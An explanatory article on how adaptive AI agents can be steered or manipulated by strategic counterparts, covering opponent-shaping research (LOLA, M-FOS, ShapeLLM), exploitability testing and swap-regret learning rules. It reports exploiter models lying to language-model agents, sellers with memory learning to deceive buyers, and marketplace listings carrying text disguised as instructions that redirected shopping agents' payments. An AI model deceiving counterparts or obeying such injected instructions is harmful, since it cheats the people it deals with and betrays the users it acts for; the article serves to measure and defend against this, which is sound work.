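# Design choices that make adaptive AI agents resistant to strategic manipulation

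## How an agent that adapts can be steered

An adaptive agent is an AI system whose behaviour changes with experience. Examples include a pricing program that lowers its offer after losing a sale and an assistant that keeps notes about the people it works for. Designers want such systems because they can't specify in advance everything a customer, a market or a code base will require. But anyone who knows how an agent responds to experience can steer it by choosing what experience to give it. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes an online marketplace where sellers let algorithms set their prices. The marketplace's owner has far more data on those algorithms than any one seller does, and can design the rules to extract as much profit as possible. Algorithms also bid in advertising auctions and allocate computing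 resources, and *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) observes that a learner's predictability becomes a liability against a party that plans ahead.

### Naive learners and shapers

Researchers usually study the problem in repeated games, in which the same parties play the same game for many rounds and can let each move depend on what happened before. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and earn the following (the row player's payoff comes first):

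| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players score 1 each when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating. When the game is repeated, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, does both. Over a hundred rounds against tit-for-tat, a player that always defects scores 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 104, while a player that always cooperates scores 300.

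A naive learner takes no account of the fact that its counterpart (any other agent or person it deals with) may react. It treats the counterpart as part of a fixed environment, works out which change in its own behaviour would earn more against the counterpart's present behaviour, and takes a small step that way. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write the rule as

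θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine each player's strategy, V₁ is the learner's expected long-run payoff, δ is the size of the step, and the gradient ∇ runs over θ₁ alone. The calculation holds θ₂ constant, though a real counterpart's strategy rarely stays put. When two such learners met in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they slid into mutual defection.

A shaper, which learning theory papers call an optimizer, plans ahead across the learner's updates. It chooses actions for their effect on what the learner will do later, and will accept a loss now if the change in the learner's behaviour brings it a larger gain afterwards. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as influencing a co-player's learning dynamics and, through them, its later behaviour.

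### How research on opponent shaping arose

Foerster and colleagues built one of the first such agents, LOLA, by changing one term in the learner's objective. A LOLA agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own payoff after the other player has taken one naive learning step Δθ₂. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can compute how a change in its own strategy would affect the other player's learning, and it changes its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the payoffs were 0 for defecting alone, −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating alone. LOLA averaged −1.28 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, which averaged −1.99 each.

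LOLA needs a model of the other party's learning rule and looks only one step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both restrictions with M-FOS, a method that treats a whole match as one move in a larger game. The shaper chooses a strategy before each match, and the other party updates afterwards by whatever rule it has. The shaper learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a hundred such updates.

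The naive learner did much worse against M-FOS, scoring −2.14 on the same prison scale while M-FOS scored −0.51. A player that defects in every round cannot score below −2, so the learner would have done better by always defecting than by learning. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative enough, then alternated between defecting and a policy that still made cooperation worthwhile. Because the learner changed its policy only in small steps, it kept adjusting to a policy that M-FOS had just dropped.

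In those matrix games, M-FOS had direct access to the learner's current strategy, which a real counterpart seldom has. Lu and colleagues removed that access in Coin Game, a small grid world where each player gains a point for any coin it picks up, and the other player loses two points if the coin was their colour. Using only past play, the shaper still scored 44.26 against the learner's −24.62, while two ordinary learners scored 4.25 each. A shaper apparently doesn't need access to a learner's internals to steer it, at least if it can play a great many practice matches against it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) has since extended the approach to language models.

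### Where an agent adapts

All the learners discussed so far changed their strategy parameters between matches. An agent built on a language model can change in more than one place.

An agent's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training. Updating them is slow and costly, but the effect lasts. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) add in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that an update that helps with one task can hurt others. The context is the text the model currently has as input, including instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier attempts. Adding a line to it can change the next response without any training, but space is limited and the effect lasts only while the text remains. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes the context window as a working memory that lets an agent adapt without changing its parameters.

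Persistent memory consists of records that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. An entry takes no longer to write than a line of context, but it can last for many sessions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several designs, including MemoryBank, which keeps a searchable history of interactions and lets entries fade according to their age and how often the agent recalls them, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which distils problem-solving strategies after each task. The agents that *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) examines depend entirely on such records, because their weights never change and everything they have learned is stored in the software around the model.

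Much of the benefit of adapting comes through the quick channels, such as context. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database. Replaying past attempts in the context raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it only to 51.6%. They also found that agents with past experience in their context often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. That habit may do little harm in a stable code repository, but a counterpart that supplies the experience could exploit it.

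An agent can therefore still adapt, and be steered, after its weights are frozen. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small sequence models that played hundred-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma. They trained one model against a wide range of fixed strategies without telling it which one it faced, and it learned to recognise its opponent from the play and settle on the best response within the match. They then froze this model and trained a second against it alone. The second model, which learned more slowly, found how to exploit the first's fast adaptation in context and push it into cooperating on unfair terms, much as naive weight updates had left agents open to shaping in the earlier experiments.

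### Being led: the Stackelberg value

A counterpart can also profit from a learner just by behaving consistently. For example, consider a game in which a leader chooses Up or Down and a follower chooses Left or Right. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays Up, which earns it one point more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left. This is the game's only equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only its own), and the leader gets 2 points and the follower 1.

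Suppose the leader instead commits in advance to playing Up with probability p, and the follower sees this commitment. The follower then earns p on average from Left and 2(1 − p) from Right, so it prefers Right as long as p is below 2/3. When the follower plays Right, the leader earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p on average, so it wants p as high as possible without making the follower switch to Left. At p = 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and by the usual convention it breaks the tie in the leader's favor. The leader then earns 11/3 and the follower 2/3. Game theorists call 11/3 the leader's Stackelberg value, which is the most a party can earn by committing to one fixed strategy when the other party responds as well as it can.

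Whether the follower suffers depends on how much the leader tries to extract through its commitment. If the leader commits to Down every time, it earns 3 and the follower earns 2, so both do better than in the equilibrium. At p = 1/2 the follower earns 1, the same as in the equilibrium, and it does worse as p rises further. When the leader extracts as much as it can, the follower earns 2/3, which it could have guaranteed without knowing anything about the leader by playing Left with probability 2/3.

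Using a close variant of this game, Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the follower must see such a commitment and the leader must be unable to reverse it. Merely announcing Down achieves nothing, because the leader would gain a point by playing Up instead, and the follower knows this.

Against a learner, the leader needs no contract. It plays the same mixed strategy every round, and the learner, which favours whatever has worked best so far, gradually moves towards the best reply. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) recounts the general result that a fixed strategy secures at least the Stackelberg value per round against any learner with low regret, meaning one that in the long run does nearly as well as the best single action in hindsight. The leader doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses. Because the Stackelberg value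 is never lower than the leader's equilibrium payoff, a strategic party does at least as well against a learner as against another strategist.

### Manipulation as a separate harm

Manipulation, as learning theorists use the idea, is what a counterpart can gain on top of this. It is the counterpart's gain from varying its behaviour to exploit how the learner adapts, beyond what its best fixed strategy would earn. If U(s) is the counterpart's average payoff per round from strategy s against a given learner, then

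gain from manipulation = max U(s) over all strategies − max U(s) over fixed strategies.

Collina and colleagues call a learning algorithm non-manipulable when this difference shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, whatever the counterpart wants. Fikioris and colleagues give an example of an algorithm that fails this test. In matching pennies, the learner wins if two coins show the same face, and the counterpart earns 1 if they differ. The counterpart's best fixed strategy is to toss a fair coin, which earns it 1/2 per round on average. But if past play fully determines the learner's next move, a counterpart that simulates the learner can mismatch it every time and earn 1 per round.

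The leader and follower show the opposite case. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that when a learner has only two actions, a common class of learning rules, those that favour the actions with the best record so far, already keeps the other player from getting more than its own Stackelberg value. (With three actions, the same rules let the other player get more in some games.) A follower that uses one of these rules in the game above is therefore safe from manipulation, and it still ends up with 2/3.

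The two harms therefore need different defences. A better learning rule can stop manipulation, but it cannot keep the follower from being led, because a good learning rule responds well to steady behaviour. The follower can help prevent this by committing to an action of its own. If it always plays Left, the leader's best choice is Up, and the follower gets 1. But if the leader has committed to Down, a follower that always plays Left gets nothing, while one that adapts gets 2.

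To measure manipulation, an evaluator also has to define a "fixed" strategy. In most of learning theory, it is the same action, or the same random mixture of actions, in every round. Under that definition, a player gains nothing by committing first in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to any mixture is to defect, and the leader's Stackelberg value is 1. In work on opponent shaping, a conditional rule such as tit-for-tat usually counts as one strategy. A player committed to tit-for-tat for a long match can expect close to 3 per round from a counterpart that responds well. An evaluator who used the benchmark of 1 in a game where players can commit to conditional rules would mistake plain reciprocity for manipulation.

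### Influence that is not manipulation

Much everyday influence on an agent falls outside the definition. A user who tells an assistant that its totals are wrong changes what it does next, and benefits. But a constant policy of pointing out errors would bring the user the whole benefit, and that policy doesn't depend on what the assistant has learned so far. The same is true of persuasion, provided the persuader would offer the same reasons and evidence at any stage. By contrast, a supplier who fills ten orders honestly, then sends the eleventh short once a purchasing agent has stopped checking deliveries, profits from the switch.

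The definition excludes a lie that a counterpart tells everyone from the first round onwards, because the counterpart gains nothing by varying its behaviour. Most people would still call such a lie manipulative. Defences built on learning rules will not catch it, so the agent has to check the facts.

Shaping can also leave both sides better off, as it did when LOLA met a naive learner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that M-FOS led every opponent tested into steady mutual cooperation when its reward was the average payoff of all players instead of its own. Weis and colleagues got a similar outcome without changing the reward. Two models that had each learned to extort shaped one another towards cooperation once they trained together.

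These cases show why harm should be measured by the learner's payoff as well as the counterpart's gain. The learner's payoff should be compared with what it would have earned if the counterpart had kept to a fixed strategy. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points to contract settings in which both sides earn more when the learner runs a manipulable algorithm than when it runs a manipulation-proof one. A designer who prevents the counterpart from gaining anything by varying its play also gives up the learner's share of those gains.

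## Testing how exploitable an adaptive agent is

Every defence against shaping has drawbacks, so a designer should first find out how much a shaper could gain from the agent and how much the agent would lose. To do this, an evaluator lists every route by which a counterpart's behaviour can change what the agent does later. The evaluator then trains or scripts an exploiter, an agent whose only goal is to profit from the one under test, and lets the two interact long enough for the agent to adapt. The evaluator compares the result with two baselines: what happens when two ordinary learners interact, and what the exploiter could have earned with its best fixed strategy. After any change to the agent's design, the evaluator should repeat the test with a newly trained exploiter.

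### Listing the channels

Suppliers who negotiate with a purchasing agent, for example, can influence it through up to three channels. Their messages enter its context and can change its next reply. The agent may also write notes about each supplier and read them before the next order, and its developer may fine-tune its weights every month on logs of past negotiations. For each channel, the evaluator needs to know who can put material into it, how soon the agent's behaviour changes, and how long the change lasts. Repeating the test with one channel switched off shows how much of the loss came through that channel.

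The test must run long enough to cover the slowest channel. An exploiter that meets the purchasing agent for one afternoon can't profit from the monthly fine-tuning, so a one-day test would miss that channel. The test should also include the end of the relationship, when a counterpart has no future business to lose. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) cites a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site.

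### A test on language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues ran a test of this kind with ShapeLLM, a method for training one language model to shape another. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. They played two-action games, choosing each move by producing a single token, such as C or D. Each episode was a 20-round game, and each trial consisted of five consecutive episodes, with five such games running in parallel.

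The learner's prompt contained the payoffs and the moves from the previous round. After each episode, the learner updated its weights by reinforcement learning to earn more per episode. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of every outcome since the start of the trial, so it could track how the learner's behaviour was changing. The shaper updated its weights only when the trial ended, to raise its total over all five episodes. After training, each pair played 100 games, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

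The table gives the average payoff per round. The prisoner's dilemma here pays a lone defector 4 instead of the usual 5.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper | Ceiling for a fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3.67 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |
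| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. Against a learner, the shaper came close to the highest possible score, while the learner cooperated almost all the time and got almost nothing in return. Both models cooperated often at the start of training. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it again gradually. It did just as well, scoring 3.98, against learners that initially cooperated only about a quarter of the time, but it had to cooperate with them for longer before it could exploit them.

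### Comparing the result with a fixed strategy

The last column of the table shows the most that any fixed strategy, including a conditional one such as tit-for-tat, could earn per round in the long run against a learner that responds well. In this prisoner's dilemma, a learner can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting, so one that responds well will average at least that much. A fixed strategy does best by mixing mutual cooperation with rounds in which it defects alone. If it defects alone in a share x of the rounds, the learner averages 3(1 − x), which is at least 1 only if x is at most 2/3. The fixed strategy averages 3(1 − x) + 4x = 3 + x, which is therefore at most 3.67.

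The shaper beat that ceiling by 0.29, and the learner earned far less than it could have guaranteed. In matching pennies, a fixed strategy earns nothing on average against a good learner, so the shaper's whole gain of 0.99 came from manipulation. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, they score 3 and 1 respectively, and if they crash, each loses 5. The shaper scored 2.98, no more than a player would get by going straight every time and waiting for the learner to start swerving, so the shaper was leading the learner rather than manipulating it.

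A real learner may respond badly even to steady behaviour, so the evaluator should run fixed strategies against it as well as measuring payoffs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* with DUOS, a learning rule they had trained to maximise an agent's long-run payoff. After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma against DUOS, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the final policy could exploit a learner that already cooperated but could not make a learner cooperate.

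That control covers only one fixed strategy, and another might have done better. A more thorough evaluator would train a second exploiter that must keep the same policy for a whole trial. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* includes such a comparison. The paper's method, Shaper, can change its play within a trial, while an earlier method, the Good Shepherd, holds one policy fixed. In a grid-world version of matching pennies, Shaper earned 0.14 per episode against naive learners and the Good Shepherd earned 0.00. But in Coin Game, the Good Shepherd earned 5.44 and Shaper 4.63. Large winnings in Coin Game are therefore weak evidence of manipulation, because a fixed policy can win as much.

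### Ruling out other explanations

The shaper in ShapeLLM had more information than the learner, which alone might explain its advantage. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this by pairing two ordinary learners and giving one of them a count of past outcomes that was reset after each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still scored 1.00, and in matching pennies, the better-informed player scored −0.05.

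In chicken, however, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 against 1.38. That advantage came from a lucky start, because that player was already going straight while the other swerved in 40% of rounds when training began. When the researchers changed the letters that the other player used for its actions, the initial bias reversed and the better-informed player finished with 1.00 against 3.00. Richer observations were therefore not enough to produce shaping. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two other things that set the shaper apart, a count that persisted across episodes and an objective that covered the whole trial.

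Such tests on language models need a similar check, because the models already have tendencies that depend on details as small as the name of an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, presenting the payoffs as a table instead of a sentence reduced the shaper's score from 3.96 to 3.50 and raised the learner's from 0.10 to 0.53. A designer should repeat the test even after changing only an agent's prompt.

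### Shaping that helps the learner

In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Hunting hares is safer but earns less. Two ordinary learners settled on hares in nine out of ten runs and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper present, both players averaged 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation to 6, the shaper got the learner to cooperate in every run, and the learner's average rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

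*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains in a more complicated setting, a simulation of companies and investors deciding how much to spend on limiting climate damage. Some agents were trained with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that favours actions good for others when the agent itself has been doing well. They produced more total wealth than agents trained by standard reinforcement learning.

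An agent that ignored every attempt to influence its learning would lose these benefits. It would also get a perfect score from an evaluator who counted any departure from the two-learner baseline as a failure. The evaluator should therefore include at least one game, such as the stag hunt, in which the learner ought to let itself be shaped.

### From one small model to larger ones

ShapeLLM shows that a language model's learning can be exploited, but it provides less evidence about how easily this would happen in practice. The experiments used one model with about two billion parameters, which could not explain, bargain or lie because each action was a single token. The researchers trained a new shaper for each opponent and adjusted the training settings from game to game, so the results describe an attacker that can practise at length against the agent it is trying to exploit. The final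 scores come from games played after training ended, so they do not show how long the learner would have stayed exploited if it had kept learning.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models in a game with conversation. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player holds a private card showing rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning card and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then propose how many coins to keep. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter exploiter against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights stayed fixed. The exploiter's earnings rose while its opponent's fell. One trick was to claim that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted, giving up coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended similarly.

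Both larger models ran at low reasoning effort, and they might have caught the false claim with more careful reasoning. But more capacity doesn't reliably protect a model. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports results from a hide-and-seek game against an opponent that models how other agents learn. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. Requesting more reasoning effort didn't consistently improve scores either. Scores also differed between the two roles, which is a reason to test an agent in every role it will play.

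The lie about scissors would have worked as well in the first round as in the last, so it isn't manipulation in the sense used here. The best-fixed-strategy baseline shows this, because an exploiter restricted to one policy can still tell the same lie every round.

### Simulated markets

Simulated markets test agents on tasks closer to the work that companies want them to do. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market of the same name, where assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent businesses such as restaurants. The researchers gave some businesses manipulative descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and text disguised as instructions to the shopper's software.

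Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of the disguised instructions, but they often redirected all of the payments made by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to the dishonest business. Every model also had a strong tendency to accept the first offer it received, which a business could exploit by replying first. The fastest business had an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones.

The researchers scripted this study's attacks in advance, and the agents on both sides had no history to learn from. Bansal and colleagues note that their market was static and suggest repeated interaction with learning as a natural extension. Sonnet 4.5 therefore resisted five known tricks, but this is little evidence of how it would handle an opponent that tries thousands of variations and keeps what works, or a seller that behaves well until the buyer trusts it.

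Lei and colleagues built a market in which GPT-4o buyers and sellers kept memories of past rounds. Each seller knew the true quality of its goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. Nobody trained the sellers to cheat, but when ratings were the only check on them, they found and exploited weaknesses in the rating system.

A seller who advertises high quality and delivers low quality gets the same price as an honest seller and saves the difference in production cost. In a second version of the market, a seller could back a claim with a deposit, which it lost if a buyer challenged the claim and proved it false. If a buyer challenges with probability q, lying about a backed item is profitable only when q times the deposit is less than the saving in production cost. Sellers deceived buyers less in this version. Test results therefore depend partly on the market's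 rules, and an agent that does well under enforced deposits may do much worse where only ratings protect it.

Differences in ability can look like manipulation in such markets, because a better negotiator can win without exploiting anyone's learning. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings, and the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. To separate ability from manipulation, the evaluator should have the same model play both the changing strategy and the fixed one. That model should be at least as strong as the counterparts the agent will meet after release.

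### How an exploitable agent passes

A trained exploiter that wins has revealed a real weakness in the agent, but a loss may mean either that the agent is robust or that the exploiter is bad. The exploiter's gains are therefore only a lower bound on what a perfect one could achieve, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes of its own test of a poker-playing agent. Results can also vary widely between exploitation methods. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, two versions of M-FOS earned 0.04 and 0.11 per episode in grid-world matching pennies, while Shaper earned 0.14 against the same kind of learner. An evaluator who had tried only the weakest method would have underestimated how exploitable the learner was by more than two-thirds.

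Stopping early has the same effect. Piche and colleagues' exploiter did badly against GPT-OSS-120B until about the 50th training step, and needed about 150 steps to start exploiting GPT-5 nano. A test that ended at step 40 would have shown no exploitation of either model. Each of these experiments took about 56 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so a company that deploys such agents can easily afford to run the test for longer.

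An exploiter can also get stuck before it has tried anything. When Garcia Segura and colleagues reversed the order in which the prompt listed the actions, both models began by choosing the first action, such as cooperation, almost every time. That outcome gave reasonably high rewards in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, and in some runs neither player ever moved away from it. An evaluator could have wrongly concluded that the learner resists shaping. Once the researchers rewarded the models for trying both actions early in training, the shaper scored 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, but one run in chicken still remained stuck.

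A simple safeguard is to run the same exploiter against an agent known to be exploitable. If it fails there too, its failure against the new agent is not evidence that the new agent resists exploitation. Piche and colleagues made a similar comparison. A training method that had beaten GPT-OSS-120B learned only to cooperate when they used it against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment. That agent punished greedy proposals and then returned to cooperation. The method's earlier success makes its later failure more informative, although an exploiter built to shape a learner might still have found a weakness.

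Another precaution is to train several exploiters by different methods and report the highest score. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of simulations with very large numbers of agents, used three, and the weaker two reached at least 94% of the strongest one's score. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could miss the same weakness. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes also reporting how much training an exploiter needed to succeed, since two agents may eventually lose equally badly even if one takes a more persistent attacker to exploit.

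Training an exploiter against the real agent sometimes takes too much computation. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes SearchBot, a program for the board game Diplomacy that was too slow to train against. The researchers instead trained their exploiter against a faster imitation of SearchBot, starting from a copy of the imitation's network. The exploiter scored at least 42% in a game with seven players, but the researchers thought SearchBot itself was almost certainly harder to exploit. Testing against a faster imitation can thus make an agent seem easier to exploit than it is. It can also miss a weakness if the imitation does not learn from experience as the original does.

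Reusing an old exploiter after changing the agent is an easy mistake. The old exploiter learned to beat the previous version, so if it fails against the new one, the agent may just have a different weakness. Lee and colleagues avoided this by training a new exploiter in each of six rounds. In each round, they froze their learning rule, trained an exploiter against it, added that exploiter to the rule's training opponents, and resumed training. In matching pennies, this reduced the rule's measured exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. The final figure reflects only what their exploiters could find, and a better exploiter might find more.

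## Choosing a learning rule that cannot be manipulated for profit

Unlike failed attacks, a mathematical proof can establish that an agent resists manipulation, provided its learning rule is simple enough to analyse. Learning theorists have shown that when an agent uses a rule with low swap regret, no single shaper can get more than its Stackelberg value in the long run, whatever the shaper wants and however well it plans. They have also shown that no other kind of rule gives the same protection in every game.

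### Regret and swap regret

Consider a purchasing agent that orders from one of three suppliers every day. At the end of the year its owner looks through the records and may find that the agent would have done better to buy from supplier B every day. Regret measures how much better. If aₜ is the action the learner took in round t, and u(j, t) is what action j would have earned in that round given what the counterpart did, then

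regret = max over j of Σₜ u(j, t) − Σₜ u(aₜ, t).

The owner may also find a subtler mistake. Perhaps no single supplier would have been better all year, but on the days when the agent bought from A, it should have bought from C. Swap regret measures mistakes of this kind:

swap regret = max over π of Σₜ u(π(aₜ), t) − Σₜ u(aₜ, t),

where π names a replacement for each action and may leave some actions as they are. Replacing every action with B is one possible π, so swap regret is never smaller than regret.

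A rule has low regret if, against every possible counterpart, its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. It has low swap regret if the same is true of its total swap regret. Hartline (2026) explains the difference intuitively in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. If the agent buys from A on some days and from B on others, something must have led it to treat those days differently, and low swap regret means that it made full use of whatever that was.

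### Multiplicative weights

The best-known rule with low regret is multiplicative weights. The learner starts by giving each action a weight of 1. In each round, it picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then multiplies each action's weight by (1 + η) raised to the power of the payoff that action would have earned in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning rate η is a small positive number.

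Suppose η is 0.1 and suppliers A, B and C would have earned the agent 1, 0.5 and 0 on the first day. Their weights become 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, so the agent picks A with about 35% probability on the second day. If the payoffs stay the same for 50 days, A's weight grows to about 117 and B's to about 11, while C's stays at 1, and the agent picks A about 91% of the time.

The random choice is essential, because a counterpart can predict a rule's next action if past play fully determines it, as in matching pennies. If the counterpart makes the predicted action earn 0 and every other action earn 1 in each round, the rule earns nothing, while repeating some single action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds.

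Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, prove that random choice with multiplicative weights works. They use a version in which an action either loses 1 or loses nothing, and the learner multiplies its weight by 1 − η when it loses. Let Fₜ be the share of the total weight on losing actions in round t, which is also the learner's expected loss. The total weight of N actions starts at N and shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηFₜ in each round. It can never fall below the weight of the best action, which is (1 − η) raised to the power of that action's total loss L*. Therefore

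N · (1 − ηF₁)(1 − ηF₂) ⋯ (1 − ηF_T) ≥ (1 − η)^L*.

Taking logarithms and simplifying shows that the learner's expected total loss is at most (1 + η)L* + (ln N)/η. This means the learner cannot lose much without reducing the weight of every action, including the best one.

A small η makes the learner slow to find good actions, and a large one makes it overreact to noise. With the best η, total regret over T rounds is at most 2√(T ln N). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 210, or 0.02 per round.

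### A learner with no regret that a shaper still exploits

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* gives a game in which low regret is not a sufficient safeguard. The shaper chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and each cell lists the shaper's payoff first. The number e is small and positive.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

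The shaper wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, which earns it 2. No fixed strategy achieves this, because the learner's best reply to Down is Mid. If the shaper plays Up with probability p, the learner prefers Mid when p is below 1/2, and the shaper gets −2. The learner prefers Right when p is between 1/2 and 1/(1 + e), and the shaper averages 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. The learner prefers Left when p is above 1/(1 + e), and the shaper gets 0. The shaper's Stackelberg value, the most it can get by committing to a fixed strategy, is therefore 0.

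A shaper can do much better by playing Up for the first half of the match and Down for the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, let e be 0.1, let the match last 1,000 rounds, and let the learner always play the action that would have earned the most so far. Multiplicative weights does nearly the same in a long match, although it shifts between actions gradually. The table shows what each action would have earned the learner by a given round.

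| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

During the first 500 rounds, Left builds up a small lead and Mid falls far behind. When the shaper switches to Down, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply by one point per round, but erasing its deficit takes the rest of the match. The shaper earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole match. With a smaller e, the average approaches 1.

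The learner's total is 0. It would also have scored 0 by playing Mid or Right throughout, and far less by playing Left, so it has no regret. But its swap regret is large, because replacing every Right with Mid would have gained it 450 points, or 0.45 per round. This per-round gain approaches 1/2 as e shrinks.

The learner in this game only misses a possible gain. It ends up with 0, as it would have if the shaper had tossed a coin between Up and Down in every round. In other settings the harm is greater. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* recounts that in repeated auctions, a seller that varies the auction over time can take everything the item is worth to a bidder using such a rule, leaving the bidder with no profit.

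### Why low swap regret prevents this

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* also proves that a shaper facing a rule with low swap regret cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds when the learner played Right, for example, the shaper used some average mixture of Up and Down. If swap regret is low, Right must be close to the best reply to that mixture, because otherwise the learner would have earned noticeably more by switching to another action in those rounds. The shaper therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to that mixture against a follower that replies with Right, which by definition cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. The same bound holds for the rounds when the learner played Left or Mid, so it holds for the whole match.

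In the two-phase game, the shaper exceeded this limit because the learner kept playing Right against pure Down. A learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it plays Right. Hartline points out that this record starts afresh when the learner switches to Right, and immediately shows Mid to be better. The learner soon moves to Mid, and the shaper then loses 2 per round by following its plan.

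Hartline's quantitative version of the theorem states that the shaper's average payoff is at most V + C·r, where V is the shaper's Stackelberg value, r is the learner's average swap regret, and C is a constant that depends on the game. Protection improves as the learner's swap regret falls, but C can be so large in some games that the improvement takes a very long time.

Low regret is enough to prevent profitable manipulation in two kinds of game. The first is a game where the learner has only two actions. The possible swaps are then to play the first action throughout, to play the second throughout, or to exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so it is small when both of those are small. The second is a constant-sum game, such as matching pennies. There the shaper can gain only what the learner loses, and it cannot push a low-regret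 learner below what the learner could secure by playing well from the start.

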